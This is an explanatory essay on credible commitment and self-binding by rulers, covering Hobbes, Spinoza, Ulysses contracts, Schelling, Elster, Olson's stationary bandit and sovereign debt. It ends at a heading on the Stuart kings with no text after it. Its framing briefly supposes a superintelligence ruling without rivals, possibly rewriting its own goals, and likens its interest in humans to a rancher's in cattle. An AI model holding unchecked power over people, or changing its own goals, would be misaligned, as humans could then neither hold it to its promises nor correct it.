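# How Rulers Bind Themselves to Be Believed, and Whether a Superintelligence Could

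## Why an unlimited ruler has trouble being believed

A credible commitment is a promise that others believe because the person making it will be unable or unwilling to break it when the time comes. Economists and political scientists apply the term mostly to governments. Governments make promises when they borrow money, grant property rights and announce policies, but they also control the courts and soldiers that enforce everyone else's promises. A bank can sue a merchant who does not pay, but someone who has lent to an absolute king can appeal only to the king's own judges.

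Some rulers have therefore tried self-binding, or precommitment, which means removing or penalising their own later options in advance. Kings have let parliaments control taxation, and elected governments have handed control of interest rates to central banks that they cannot easily overrule. A superintelligence, meaning an AI system far more capable than humans, would also have trouble being believed if it faced no rival and wanted humans to rely on its promises.

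A ruler's credibility affects private investment as well as his own ability to borrow. In *Constitutions and Commitment*, a study of seventeenth-century England, North and Weingast (1989) argue that the likelier a sovereign is to change property rights in his own favour, the less people expect to earn from investing, and so the less they invest. On their account, two countries with identical laws can have very different economies if one country's ruler can revise those laws whenever he likes.

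### Can a sovereign be subject to his own laws?

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes gave the problem its best-known form in *Leviathan* (1651), which he wrote during the English civil wars. In the chapter *Of Civil Laws*, he argues that the sovereign, whether one man or an assembly, is not subject to the laws, because he makes them and can repeal any that trouble him, and someone who can be free whenever he wants is free already. "He that can bind, can release," Hobbes wrote, and so a person "bound to himself only, is not bound".

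Hobbes argues in *Of Those Things That Weaken, or Tend to the Dissolution of a Commonwealth* that a country can't solve this problem by appointing a judge over the sovereign. A judge with power to punish the sovereign would be a new sovereign, who would need a judge above him, and so on without end.

The regress works only if whoever can hold a ruler to a law must have supreme power over him, which is doubtful. A court that can refuse to enforce an unlawful tax, and can do nothing else, has not taken over the state, and two bodies can each block the other without a third above both. Hobbes knew of such schemes and thought them ruinous. He held that divided powers "mutually destroy each other" and that a kingdom where an assembly raises the money while one man commands has split into factions. In *Of the Office of the Sovereign Representative* he went further, saying that a sovereign who gives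 up the power to tax, to judge or to make war breaches his duty.

That warning is odd, because a sovereign who really could not bind himself would hardly need it. Hobbes conceded that kings had bound themselves and regretted it. Some gave power away expecting to take it back whenever they liked, and he thought they reasoned badly, because foreign states would support whoever held them to their promises. William the Conqueror swore to respect the liberty of the Church, and when Henry II later quarrelled with Archbishop Thomas Becket over it, the Pope backed Becket. The French backed the barons against King John. So Hobbes's conclusion holds for a ruler who is bound only to himself, but his own examples concern rulers whom others could hurt.

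Jean Bodin, a French jurist, had made much the same argument in his *Six Books of the Commonwealth*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jean Bodin* dates to 1576. Catholics and Huguenots were then at war in France, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jean Bodin* recounts that he believed only an absolute and undivided sovereign could restore peace. He argued that nobody can owe an obligation that depends entirely on his own free will, and he likened the king to the Pope, who under canon law can never tie his own hands.

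Bodin did allow one exception that matters to lenders, because he distinguished laws from covenants. A law is a command from prince to subject, while a covenant is mutual, and neither side may break it to the other's harm without the other's consent. A loan is a covenant, so Bodin's king must repay his debts under the law of God and of nature, just as a private man must. But Bodin gave no one on earth the power to make the king pay, since he denied that parliaments or estates had any authority over him.

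In *Of the Liberty of Subjects*, Hobbes allowed a subject to sue the sovereign over a debt, before judges the sovereign appointed, but only if the sovereign based his claim on an existing law. The subject could not sue if the sovereign took the money by virtue of his power. A lender could therefore go to court over an honest disagreement about what the king owed, but had no legal recourse against a king who had decided to keep the money.

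### The Persian kings, and Aragon

The Dutch philosopher Baruch Spinoza took the opposite view in *Of Monarchy (Continuation)*, a chapter of the *Political Treatise* he left unfinished at his death in 1677. He wrote that experience gives no reason to doubt that laws can be fixed so firmly that even the king cannot abolish them. The Persians worshipped their kings as gods, yet those kings could not revoke a law once they had made it.

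Spinoza cites the Book of Daniel as evidence. King Darius signs a decree, finds that it condemns his servant Daniel to the lions, spends a day looking for a way out, and gives in when his officials remind him that no royal decree can be changed. He argues that the fundamental laws are the king's standing orders, so ministers who refuse a later command that contradicts those laws are still obeying the king, much as Ulysses' crew obeyed him by leaving him tied to the mast.

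This adds the ruler's staff to Hobbes's picture. A king can get rid of a law only if judges, tax collectors and soldiers act on the new order, and they might not. One story from scripture is thin support for a general claim about why they would refuse. In that story, the law held because the officials who could enforce it wanted it to hold, having devised the decree to destroy Daniel.

Spinoza warned that citizens have no security if their liberty depends on "the weak assistance of the laws." He argued that a constitution lasts only if the king cannot abolish it without angering most of an armed people.

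Spinoza's example was the Spanish kingdom of Aragon, where a council of seventeen, led by a president called the Justice, could annul the king's sentences, and any citizen could summon the king before it. Parts of his history are legend. When the crown passed to Ferdinand, his Castilian counsellors urged him to abolish these rights. Ferdinand refused because he had sworn to keep them, and because he thought the kingdom would be stable only while neither the king nor his subjects had more power than the other. After him, Spinoza wrote, the Aragonese kept their liberties only by the favour of kings who had grown too powerful, until Philip II crushed them and left them with only the names and forms of liberty.

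Aragon had, and then lost, what is now called a *self-enforcing* arrangement. An arrangement is self-enforcing when each party with the power to break it prefers to keep it. North and Weingast hold that a constitution can restrain a ruler only if the main parties still have reason to abide by the bargain after they have struck it.

### Why a ruler would want to be bound

People bind themselves for different reasons, which are easy to confuse. One is to resist their own later weakness, as Ulysses did. Jon Elster's *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) reports that many writers see constitutions this way, as a society's protection against its own predictable tendency to decide unwisely. A ruler with this motive would want the restraint even if nobody else knew about it.

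A ruler may also want a settlement to outlast him, which means binding successors who never agreed to it. Bodin observed that a prince's grants and privileges had force only during his lifetime, so towns and guilds in France asked each new king to confirm theirs.

The reason that matters here is that a ruler wants others to believe him. Even a ruler with perfect self-control and no interest in who comes after him can want limits on his power, because what other people do today depends on what they expect him to do tomorrow. This is a harder test than self-control, because other people must be able to see beforehand that the restraint would stop him, so a secret restraint would not help, however strong it was.

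### A loan of 100

Suppose a ruler borrows 100, turns it into 150, and owes 110 at the end of the year. He keeps 40 if he repays and 150 if he defaults without consequence.

The lender has to act first, and as Hobbes wrote in *Of the First and Second Natural Laws, and of Contracts*, whoever performs first "has no assurance the other will perform after". She can see that the ruler will prefer 150 to 40, so she keeps her money. Because he is free to default, the ruler gets nothing instead of the 40 that an honest loan would have left him.

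This is a case of *time inconsistency*, in which the best plan to announce today is no longer the best action once others have relied on it. Before the loan, the ruler's best plan is to repay, since a believed promise is worth 40 and a disbelieved one is worth nothing. After the loan, his best action is to default because he already has the money, even though his tastes and character have not changed.

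Kydland and Prescott (1977) made the idea central to economics in *Rules Rather than Discretion*. The Nobel Prize committee's background paper for their award (2004) lists tax rates and monetary policy among the decisions the problem affects. Stokey (2003) points out in *"Rules vs. Discretion" after Twenty-Five Years* that the surprise was that the problem arises even without a greedy despot, in a society of identical households with identical tastes where no one is trying to exploit anyone.

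Good intentions can cause time inconsistency, as the flood relief example in the St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* shows. A government doesn't want people to build on a flood plain, so it announces that it will never help those who do. If people believed this, they would build elsewhere. But a kind government will help once families are living there and the river is rising. People foresee this, so they build on the flood plain anyway.

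Suppose now that defaulting on the loan brings a penalty of size *C*. The ruler compares 40 with 150 − *C*, and he repays if *C* is at least 110 (assuming that he repays when indifferent, at exactly 110). The lender can see this, so she lends, he repays, and nobody imposes the penalty. Exposing himself to the penalty leaves the ruler 40 better off.

The ruler gets the 150 whether or not he repays, so a more profitable use for the money doesn't make him more likely to repay. He repays only if the penalty for defaulting is at least as large as the debt. Even a weak penalty lets him borrow something. A penalty of 80 makes his promise to repay any debt up to 80 believable, which at 10% interest supports a loan of about 73.

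Hobbes's argument applies fully to the penalty. If the ruler imposes it, or can cancel it without harm to himself, *C* is zero no matter what penalty is written into law. The loss has to come from something he does not control, or could take control of only by harming himself.

The penalty also has to come soon enough for him to care. A *discount factor* is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the present worth of one unit received next period, and a patient actor's is close to 1. Suppose a ruler owes 110 and would face a penalty of 130 a year after defaulting. If his discount factor is 0.9, the penalty is equivalent to losing 117 now, so he repays. At 0.5 it is equivalent to losing 65, and he defaults.

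The same ruler can fit both descriptions at different times. North and Weingast note that sovereigns discounted the future heavily when war threatened their survival, and they point to a long record of broken debt agreements under the strain of major wars. They therefore doubt that the prospect of losing future loans, a delayed penalty, was enough to keep early modern kings honest. A ruler can win trust by building a record of responsible behaviour or by accepting rules that leave him no room to misbehave, but they write that they had very seldom observed rulers win it through their record.

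### Reading belief from the interest rate

So far the lender has either trusted the ruler or refused him. Real lenders are usually somewhere in between, and the interest rate gives a rough measure of where. Suppose that lenders need to earn 5% on average, and that with probability *p* they expect to lose everything. They will ask for a rate *r* at which the average comes out right:

(1 − *p*)(1 + *r*) = 1.05, so *r* = 1.05/(1 − *p*) − 1.

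With a 10% chance of total default, the interest rate is 1.05/0.9 − 1, or about 16.7%. Lenders charge the 11.7 points above the basic 5% to cover the risk that the ruler won't repay.

| Chance of total default | Rate lenders ask |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% |
| 1% | 6.1% |
| 5% | 10.5% |
| 10% | 16.7% |
| 25% | 40.0% |
| 50% | 110.0% |

Historians run the calculation backwards, using the rate a king paid to infer how far his lenders trusted him. They have to do this carefully, because different risks can produce the same rate. A lender who expects a 10% chance of losing half of what the ruler owes her will ask for 10.5%, as she would for a 5% chance of losing all of it. The basic 5% can also change. When capital becomes more plentiful, for instance, a king's rate falls even though nobody trusts him more.

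Lenders' doubt can also cause the default they fear. Suppose the ruler's penalty for defaulting is exactly 110. If lenders are sure he will repay, they ask for 105 back, and he pays. If they see a 10% chance of default, they ask for 116.7, which is more than the penalty, so he would rather default. Lending is possible only while they put the chance of default at about 4.5% or less, the point at which they ask for 110. Above that, no interest rate can make up for the risk, because raising the rate only makes default more attractive, and lending stops.

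A king who cannot borrow at a rate he will accept may force people to lend to him, and the interest rate on a forced loan does not measure how much lenders trust him. The Stuart kings of England took most of their loans under threat. According to North and Weingast, the Crown borrowed £111,891 this way in 1604–05, nominally for one year, and still owed £20,363 in December 1609.

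## Precommitment theory and the need for someone else to hold the constraint

A ruler who wants to borrow needs a penalty for default that he cannot cancel. Theorists of precommitment have studied where such a penalty could come from, though their favourite example, Homer's Ulysses, has no lender to convince. He wants to hear the Sirens, whose song draws sailors to their deaths, and survive.

### Ulysses and his crew

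The goddess Circe has warned Ulysses that once he hears the Sirens' song, he will want only to reach them. So he has his men tie him to the mast so that he can't go. He orders them to ignore anything he tells them while the song lasts, and to tie him tighter if he begs. The order lapses once the ship has passed the island.

The ropes would have been useless if Ulysses had not also ordered his crew to ignore him, since he commanded the men who tied the knots. The condition for releasing him depended on where the ship was, which the crew could see for themselves, rather than on his assurance that he felt better.

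The crew had wax in their ears, so the song could not tempt them. They also had their own reason to keep Ulysses tied up, because they would have been aboard if the ship had turned towards the island. Later, Ulysses makes them swear not to touch the cattle of the Sun god, but when they run short of food they kill and eat the cattle while he sleeps. The story proves nothing about real crews, but in it the men's obedience depends on whether an order protects them or leaves them hungry.

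### What counts as binding oneself

In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), Elster tried to define what Ulysses had done, using five criteria that Rothwell (2017) reviews. First, a person binds himself by doing one thing now in order to make it likelier that he will do another later. A smoker who forgets his lighter has not bound himself, even if he smokes less, because he did not leave it behind for that purpose. Second, the act must do more than add to his later options, as saving money does. Third, it must set off some causal process in the outside world, so simply resolving to be strong does not count. Fourth, it must be easier than resisting the temptation unaided, because a smoker with the willpower for a gruelling cure could use it to stop smoking. Fifth, it must be an act rather than an omission, since a person who prefers to stay in some situation might never have chosen to enter it.

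Elster thought people could also bind themselves by making an act less attractive while leaving it possible. A man who tells his friends that he has given up smoking can still smoke, but they will make sarcastic comments if he does. Similarly, the penalty of 110 in the loan example leaves the ruler able to default, but he can't keep the whole 150 if he does. Elster thought that changing the rewards, or changing one's own desires (which for an AI system might mean rewriting its goals), was usually more practical than making the act impossible.

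Verbeek (2007), in *Rational Self-Commitment*, doubts that committing oneself requires an external constraint. His Ulysses is an office worker who decides, before he passes a bar called the Sirens, to go home to dinner. He expects to want a drink when his friends call out, but he distrusts the judgment he will have then. Verbeek argues that this gives him good reason to make a plan and act on it, and that the plan makes going into the bar irrational, though still possible. He rejects Scott Shapiro's stronger view that a genuine decision removes the option, because deciding would then be a perfect cure for weakness of will.

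Verbeek may well be right about the man outside the bar, but a lender cannot tell whether a ruler has made a plan or only says he has.

### The holder who sells

Elster (2003), in *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it*, calls precommitment strategic when it is meant to change what other people do, as a ruler's is. In the classic account of strategic precommitment, *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) argued that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". He recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he got the idea as a graduate student, from reviews of a game theory book he had not read, and then kept seeing it in practice when he negotiated foreign aid.

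In his example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows it. The buyer says he will pay no more than $16,000, but the seller has no reason to believe him. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with someone else, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At a price of $17,000, the house would now cost him $22,000, which is more than it is worth to him. His claim is now true, and the seller can either take $16,000 or keep the house.

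The seller can get around this commitment by paying the person on the other side of the bet to call it off. That person collects nothing if the sale goes through at $16,000, so he does better by accepting a modest sum. Schelling thought most contractual commitments had this flaw. They move the bargaining to a different person, in the hope that he will be harder to reach or have less reason to give way.

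Schelling suggested several ways to fix this. The buyer could bet with so many people that nobody could afford to gather them all. He could deal with a firm whose business depends on never renegotiating, or send an agent whose instructions nobody can change in time, such as one who answers to a board of directors that cannot meet again for months. An agent can also have interests of its own. An insurance company, for example, can threaten to go to court more convincingly than a private citizen, because it has to protect its reputation for the next accident. Schelling warned that the other side has to be able to see and understand the commitment, or the buyer has given up his flexibility for nothing.

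A ruler's promise to repay is harder to protect than the buyer's bet. In Schelling's example, the seller wants to cancel the buyer's commitment, but here the ruler himself will want to buy off whoever holds him to his promise, and he can offer and threaten far more than a man selling a house. Ancient enemies handled this crudely by exchanging hostages, a practice Schelling mentions among the forerunners of modern arms control. A king whose son lived at a rival's court could not cancel the penalty for breaking his word.

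### Can a society tie itself to the mast?

Ulysses was one man, but in 1979 Elster suggested that a democracy could bind itself as he did, and gave periodic elections and independent central banks as examples. He later took much of this back. *Ulises revisitado*, which he describes as partly an exercise in self-criticism, repeats a remark by his mentor, the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip, that in politics people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others. Elster thinks this is too extreme, but nearer the truth than the idea that constitutions are essentially acts of self-binding. He now says that no electorate ever gave up the power to recall its representatives in order to protect itself from its own impulsiveness. The politicians' motives are a likelier explanation for why voters lack that power.

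His best case comes from the French Revolution. In July 1789 Louis XVI massed troops around Versailles, where the constituent assembly was meeting, and in September he ordered a regiment in Flanders to march on Paris. With this in mind, and without giving the king a say, the assembly wrote a rule into its constitution of 1791 that forbade him to bring troops within about 59 kilometres of the legislature unless the legislature asked for them or agreed.

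Majorities can do the same to minorities. Suppose 51% of a constituent assembly favour strong property rights but fear they will soon be outnumbered. They can write those rights into the constitution by simple majority and require 67% to repeal them. This binds the other 49% and whoever comes later, without the majority giving up anything it wanted to do.

Elster's other difficulty is enforcement. A person who inherits a fortune can put it into a certificate that he cannot cash for a year, because the bank will enforce the restriction. A society has no outside enforcer apart from bodies such as the International Monetary Fund, and even they can only discourage a country from breaking its word. Elster notes that when India's supreme court struck down laws as unconstitutional, parliament regularly responded by amending the constitution. By the time of *Ulysses Unbound*, he doubted both that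 constitutions were self-binding and that they necessarily bound anyone.

Elster still accepts some cases as real. In 1989–90 the Hungarian constituent assembly created a powerful court that could strike down parliament's laws, which he calls an explicit act of self-binding. Romania's assembly also set up a constitutional court in 1991, but left a way to overturn its decisions.

This criticism weakens a democracy's claim to have bound itself more than it weakens a king's, because a king can be constrained by everyone else, including the foreign powers whose meddling Hobbes complained of. A lender also doesn't care who imposed the constraint. Parisians could trust the rule of 1791 more than a promise from Louis, even though it was not self-binding, because the assembly had its own reasons for keeping his soldiers away. The criticism applies in full to a ruler who already controls the courts,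 the army and the treasury, since nobody is left to enforce a constraint on him.

Constraints that are too rigid can also backfire. Alexis de Tocqueville, who helped draft the French constitution of 1848, thought it safer to make orderly change easy than to try to make a form of government permanent. He compared the French to lunatics whom one should avoid tying up because the restraint might enrage them.

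### Who is entitled to bind whom

Even a constraint that holds may lack authority. Rousseau thought it absurd for the will to bind itself for the future. Holmes (1988) opens *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy* with that remark and asks how government by consent can fit with a constitution that dead people made hard to change. He answers that constitutional limits make self-government possible. People cannot decide anything together until they have settled how to decide, and if they can challenge the method every time, they never reach the question itself. Holmes compares constitutional rules to the rules of grammar, which let people say things.

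Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher, replied in *Law and Disagreement* (1999), and Kis sets out Waldron's objections and tries to answer them in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited*. Waldron argues that choosing a procedure is not precommitment, because any result of the procedure is valid, whereas Ulysses ruled out one particular act. A bill of rights that judges enforce does rule out particular laws, but Waldron thinks it still differs from Ulysses's case. Ulysses bound himself while he was in his right mind because he knew he would later lose it. The people who write a constitution and the majority who later want to pass a forbidden law are both in their right minds, and they disagree in good faith about justice. Waldron sees no reason to treat the earlier majority as the people's true voice and the later one as mad. A rule that delays legislation would deal with the danger of a passing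 panic.

He also thought judges were nothing like the crew. Ulysses gave an exact instruction, whereas a constitution contains abstract principles that judges have to interpret. Waldron imagines a drinker at a party who gives his car keys to a friend for the night. The drinker's baby, who is with him, then falls ill, and nobody else there is fit or licensed to drive. A box with a time lock would keep the keys whatever happened, but the friend might hand them back. The drinker has therefore passed the decision to his friend rather than settled it in advance.

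Waldron wrote that anyone who thinks the Ulysses story fits constitutions "is an idiot". The Canadian philosopher Wil Waluchow nonetheless found "considerable truth in the Ulysses metaphor", despite deep disagreement about what rights require in practice. Eisgruber (2012), in *Democracy and Disagreement*, objects that Waldron underestimates how complicated the institutions of self-government are.

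The most damaging reply comes from Kis, who argues that Waldron's objections also apply to elected parliaments, which Waldron accepts as self-government. Members of parliament are a tiny part of the population, the public often disagrees with them, and they vote on their own judgment instead of taking orders from voters. Rousseau concluded that a people with a parliament has made itself a servant. Waldron does not want that conclusion, so he must explain how people can hand over decisions and still govern themselves.

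Kis's own account requires only that some procedures tend to produce better decisions than others, and no longer that the earlier decision-makers be saner than the later ones. People can have evidence about which procedures work better even when they disagree over each decision. A theorem of the Marquis de Condorcet favours mass votes if voters are right more often than not and stay as accurate as the group grows. If each voter is independently right 60% of the time, a majority vote among three is right about 65% of the time, and among 101 about 98%. But Kis points out that one voter among millions has almost no chance of deciding the result, and so has little reason to study the question. If accuracy drops to 48%, a majority vote among 101 is right only about a third of the time. A perfectly calm people could therefore have good reason to leave lawmaking to a smaller, better-informed body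 that it does not instruct.

Waldron and Kis are arguing about legitimacy, while a lender mainly wants to know whether the judges will stand firm. But a dispute about authority can weaken the constraint, because judges who doubt that an old rule deserves obedience are less likely to defy a living king to uphold it. For the lender, the independent judgment that worried Waldron is more of an asset. Kis says that the crew act as if they were Ulysses' own organs, but real organs would have obeyed his order to untie him, and the crew had to be able to refuse it.

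### When the patient refuses

Psychiatry has a practical version of the problem, known as a Ulysses contract. The idea is at least as old as Seneca, who wrote of people who had lost their self-control in sickness and ordered that nobody obey them when they were ill. In a hypothetical case, a woman with bipolar disorder has twice emptied her savings during manic episodes. While she is well, she signs a document asking her doctors to admit and treat her at the first signs of another episode, even if she refuses. Months later she has stopped sleeping and plans to sell her flat. She feels better than she has in years, and she tells the doctors that she was depressed and frightened when she signed.

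The doctors have two conflicting statements from the same person, and no spell to explain the change. They can't just follow the wiser one, because adults are allowed to make unwise choices about their own treatment. They usually ask whether she has *capacity*, the ability to understand a decision, weigh it and communicate a choice. If she clearly lacks it, her refusal carries little weight even without the contract, but if she clearly has it, enforcing the contract means forcing treatment on a competent adult. The contract makes the most difference early in an episode, when the doctors will find it hardest to tell whether she is ill or has changed her mind.

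Someone else therefore has to decide which of her statements counts, which gives that person power over her. She can limit this power in advance by naming the signs that bring the contract into force (three nights without sleep, say), the treatments she accepts and the date on which it ends. Signs that a stranger could check serve the purpose that the ship's position served for Ulysses, but they leave some room for judgment, and a tired family may have its own reasons for finding her ill. Enforcing the contract is easier than deciding when it applies, because the doctors and courts are backed by the state, which is much stronger than she is.

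For a sovereign, enforcement is the harder part. No doctor has power over him, and he may be able to punish anyone who says that his latest order does not count.

Krzysztof Pelc, a political scientist at Oxford, often asks his graduate students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. He raises the question in *Ulysses Unbound*, an essay that shares Elster's title and is adapted from a lecture Pelc gave in November 2025. The abstract in the University of Oxford's *Lester B. Pearson Inaugural Lecture* compares governments that print money before an election to people who give in to anger or gluttony. Its question is when the limits that people or governments put on themselves make them freer, and when they become a form of domination.

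In Homer, Ulysses warned his crew that he would beg to be released, so when he begged, they had good reason to keep following his earlier order. A ruler can copy this by announcing which of his future commands officials should disregard, but this works only for lapses he foresees. Suppose a king forbids his treasurer ever to touch the money set aside for lenders. Ten years later an enemy army lands, and the king orders the treasurer to hand the money over. This may be the temptation the king had in mind, or it may be an emergency he would have exempted if he had thought of it. Like the friend with the car keys, the treasurer has to judge which it is.

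### What a ruler needs

A ruler who wants people to believe him needs someone independent of him to hold the constraint. A court with its own name and building isn't independent if he can dismiss the judges or stop paying them whenever he likes, because it can then refuse him only for as long as he tolerates it.

The holder also has to refuse when the ruler countermands the original order. Spinoza argues that officials who refuse the later order are still obeying the king. An honest judge can learn from this argument what to do, but it gives him no motive for doing it. Homer's crew and Schelling's insurance company had a motive to refuse, but the man who took the house buyer's bet did not.

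Finally, the constraint has to cost more to undo than to create. For the loan of 100, the ruler will pay at most 40, his gain from being believed, to set the constraint up, but undoing it has to cost him at least the 110 he owes. That cost includes any bribe to the holder. If the holder would lose only 20 by letting go, the ruler can pay him 30, default, and come out 80 ahead.

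## Reputation and the ruler's interest in the future

The easiest penalty to arrange is the loss of future business. A cheated lender can refuse to lend to the ruler again, and she needs no court or parliament to do it. This is also the weakest limit a ruler can accept, because he gives up none of his power and keeps his word only while he wants another loan.

### What the next loan is worth

Suppose the ruler can borrow 100 every year, turn it into 150 and repay 110, so that each year's borrowing is worth 40 to him. Call that yearly gain *V*, the debt *D* and his discount factor *d*. If he defaults, he keeps an extra *D* this year and nobody ever lends to him again. Seen from today, the loans he gives up are worth

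*dV* + *d*²*V* + *d*³*V* + … = *V* × *d*/(1 − *d*).

(To get the right-hand side, call the sum *S*. Everything after the first term is *d* times *S*, so *S* = *dV* + *dS*.) He therefore honours the debt if

*D* ≤ *V* × *d*/(1 − *d*).

With *D* at 110 and *V* at 40, he repays if *d* is at least 110/150, or about 0.733. A ruler with a discount factor of 0.9 repays, because his future loans are worth 360 to him, well above 110.

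The discount factor must also account for the chance that he won't survive to borrow again. Suppose a war cuts his chance of surviving each year to 0.7. His effective discount factor falls to 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, so his future loans are worth only about 68 and he defaults.

If the danger lasts only one year, though, and he expects to be safe afterwards, his future loans are still worth 252, and he repays unless his chance of surviving that year is below about 31%. This assumes that the money doesn't affect whether he survives. If 110 would pay for the troops that keep him on his throne, it is worth far more to him than 110.

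A cautious lender can't solve the problem by always lending less. If she halves the loans, the debt falls to 55 and the yearly gain to 20, so the ruler still needs a discount factor of 0.733. Smaller loans do help if the first part of each loan is the most valuable to him. The arrangement also fails if both sides know which loan will be the last. The ruler would not repay that loan, so nobody would make it. The loan before it would then become the last, and the same reasoning rules out every earlier loan.

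### The bandit who settles down

A ruler makes a similar calculation about everything his subjects own. Olson (1993) recalls in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* that he came to his theory by chance, while reading about China in the 1920s, when warlords held much of the country. One warlord, Feng Yu-hsiang, taxed his subjects heavily and kept much of the proceeds, but most of them seem to have preferred him to roving bandits such as White Wolf, whose army he defeated.

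Olson argues that a roving bandit has no reason to leave anything behind, and people who expect to lose everything produce very little. A bandit who settles down and keeps other bandits out can take from the same people every year. He does better by taking a regular share and leaving them a reason to work, so he protects them and pays for things that make them more productive.

Olson calls this stake in the output of the whole society an *encompassing interest*, measured by the share the ruler collects. A ruler who gets a third of any rise in national income will spend on roads or policing until one more coin spent raises that income by only three coins, because his third then just repays what he spent.

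The ruler will also raise taxes until a further rise would lose him money. Suppose he reaches that point at a tax rate of one third, where collecting another dollar shrinks national income by three dollars and so loses him a dollar in tax revenue. A ruling majority that earned a third of the country's income in the market would lose another dollar in earnings, so it would stop at a lower rate. An encompassing interest can therefore make a ruler protect production while he takes as much of it as he can.

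This protection depends on how much the ruler values future income. Suppose he can seize a mill worth 100 or leave it alone and collect 12 in tax every year, starting next year. At a discount factor of 0.9, the future tax is worth 108 to him, so he leaves the mill alone. At 0.63, it is worth about 20, so he seizes the mill. In Olson's account, an autocrat with no reason to care about future output becomes a roving bandit again.

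Olson thought this gave subjects good reason to mean it when they said "long live the king". An heir helps too, because an old king who cares about his dynasty has a reason to look beyond his own death. But absolute power makes successions uncertain, since anyone strong enough to guarantee the heir's throne would also be strong enough to restrain or remove the king. Olson concluded that an autocrat's promises are never completely credible, because no judge can hold him to them and his subjects can't tell when he might start to take a short view. Olson found no long, unbroken line of absolute rulers who all respected their subjects' property and contracts.

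In *Are stationary bandits better?* (Marginal Revolution, 2006), the economist Tyler Cowen doubts that stationary bandits are so much better than roving ones. He objects that Olson treats them as something like profit-maximisers, and he gives Stalin and Mao as real examples of stationary bandits. Olson did allow for rulers who want armies, prestige and territory more than luxuries, and he noted how much of the Soviet Union's output its dictators spent on such things. That answers only part of the objection, because a ruler may also want something that destroys output.

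Even a ruler who fits the theory has a reason to protect people only as far as their work is useful to him. Olson compares him to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle, which is limited comfort to the cattle. (Some writers on AI have since asked whether a superintelligence would have an encompassing interest in humans.)

### Why not keep the money?

The repayment condition assumed that a ruler who defaults spends the money and then has nothing to invest, but he could invest some of it instead. Suppose he refuses to pay the 110, sets 100 aside for next year's project and spends the other 50. Next year the project gives him 150 again, and he does the same. He has 50 to spend every year, while an honest ruler has 40. The extra 10 is the interest he no longer pays, and he gains it no matter how patient he is.

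In *Sovereign Debt*, Bulow and Rogoff (1988) proved a general version of this for a small country that borrows from competing foreign lenders. They wrote after the 1973–1982 boom in lending to poorer countries, when many economists thought that countries repaid to protect their reputations. Foreign loans help the small country invest and keep its spending steady when its income varies. If it defaults, it can't borrow again, but it can still buy foreign assets and pay in advance for insurance against bad years.

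Their proof starts from the fact that lenders will never let the debt exceed the value of everything the country will produce in future. So there must be some highest fraction of that value, *k*, that the debt ever reaches. The country waits until its debt is close to this maximum and then stops paying. Each year from then on, it puts the money it would have repaid into a fund abroad, but keeps back *k* times that year's output.

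The fund's balance equals the gap between the ceiling and what the debt would have been, so it can't fall below zero even in the worst year. The country gets all the protection the loans gave it and pays less. Lenders can foresee this, so *k* must be zero, which means they never lend on reputation.

Bulow and Rogoff also considered lenders who can harm the country directly, such as by blocking its trade or seizing its assets abroad. The country can then borrow at most what that harm would cost it, and a good reputation adds nothing. The harm works much like the fixed penalty in the loan of 100, and the creditors' home courts enforce it.

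One reply is that a defaulter needs somewhere safe to put the money. Bulow and Rogoff assume that courts in foreign investors' own countries make them keep their promises. If the defaulter's banker could also break his word, saving abroad would be less attractive. The country could hoard gold, but gold earns no interest and pays nothing extra after a bad harvest. This reply does not help the lender in the loan of 100, because that ruler can put the money into his own project and needs no banker.

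Insurance might also fail to cover some misfortunes that lenders can see but nobody could prove in court. Bulow and Rogoff answer that much of a small country's risk, such as the price of its exports, follows world markets, where it can buy protection. They accept that a default might damage other relationships, perhaps by starting a trade war, but they count that as a direct cost, which limits the debt as any other direct cost would. They are less sure about a government that knows more about its economy than its lenders do. A default by such a government might persuade investors that the country is poorer than it looks, and they would offer it worse terms. Bulow and Rogoff expected their argument to hold in this case too, but they had not proved it.

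They also drew on historical work by Barry Eichengreen and by Peter Lindert and Peter Morton, which suggested that poorer countries' access to credit depended on their trade and national income, not on their repayment record. Defaulters usually did have to settle their old debts before they could borrow again. That looks like an effect of reputation, but it fits equally well with creditors having legal claims to bargain over.

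Lenders must also stay away long enough to deter default. In the loan example, a ruler with a discount factor of 0.9 loses about 98 if they shut him out for three years, so he defaults. Four years would cost him about 124, so he would repay. But each lender has to guess how long the others will keep refusing to lend.

### Lenders a king could replace

North and Weingast cite Veitch's *Repudiations and Confiscations by the Medieval State* (1986) for the finding that medieval states had strong reasons to build a reputation for repaying loans, and mostly did. The large repudiations came when a second, usually richer source of money appeared. Edward I of England confiscated the wealth of the Jews once Italian merchants were operating on a larger scale. Philip IV of France did the same to the Templars, a crusading order that had become a major lender. Veitch cites a rough estimate that England's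 Jews owned no more than £6,000 by then, while the Italians bought over £23,000 of English wool in a typical year.

In the repayment condition, *V* is what the ruler would lose by falling out with these particular lenders. If newcomers offer him loans worth 35 a year, losing the old lenders costs him only 5 a year. At a discount factor of 0.9, that loss comes to 45, too little to deter him from defaulting on a debt of 110. A lender can therefore rely on a king's reputation only while he expects to survive and to keep needing her loans.

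This holds only if the newcomers don't mind how he treated their predecessors. In *Confiscation by the Ruler*, Barzel (1992) writes that the Italians evidently did not think they were in similar danger, but says he does not know why.

Barzel argues instead that the Jews had been protected by the taxes they paid the king. The Church forbade Christians to charge one another interest, and English kings mostly enforced the ban, so Jewish lenders could charge the king's subjects high rates, often around 43% a year. The king then taxed the lenders. One historian estimates that he got about £3,000 a year this way in the later twelfth century. He would have lost this income if he had seized their loans, so his promise to leave them alone was self-enforcing as long as the income was large enough.

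Italian lenders, whom the king apparently did not tax, started business in England in 1223. In 1239 Henry III demanded a third of everything the Jews owned, and over the next two decades his taxes ruined them. Edward expelled those who remained in 1290, apparently giving way to anti-Semitic feeling. Most of the dispossession therefore came before Edward's reign, and the £6,000 figure, which is based on a tax of 1274, measures only what remained after Henry's taxes. Barzel calls his evidence spotty, and he had too little to test his account on France. In his account too, the Jewish lenders lost their protection when the king could do without them.

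### The Stuart kings and their creditors

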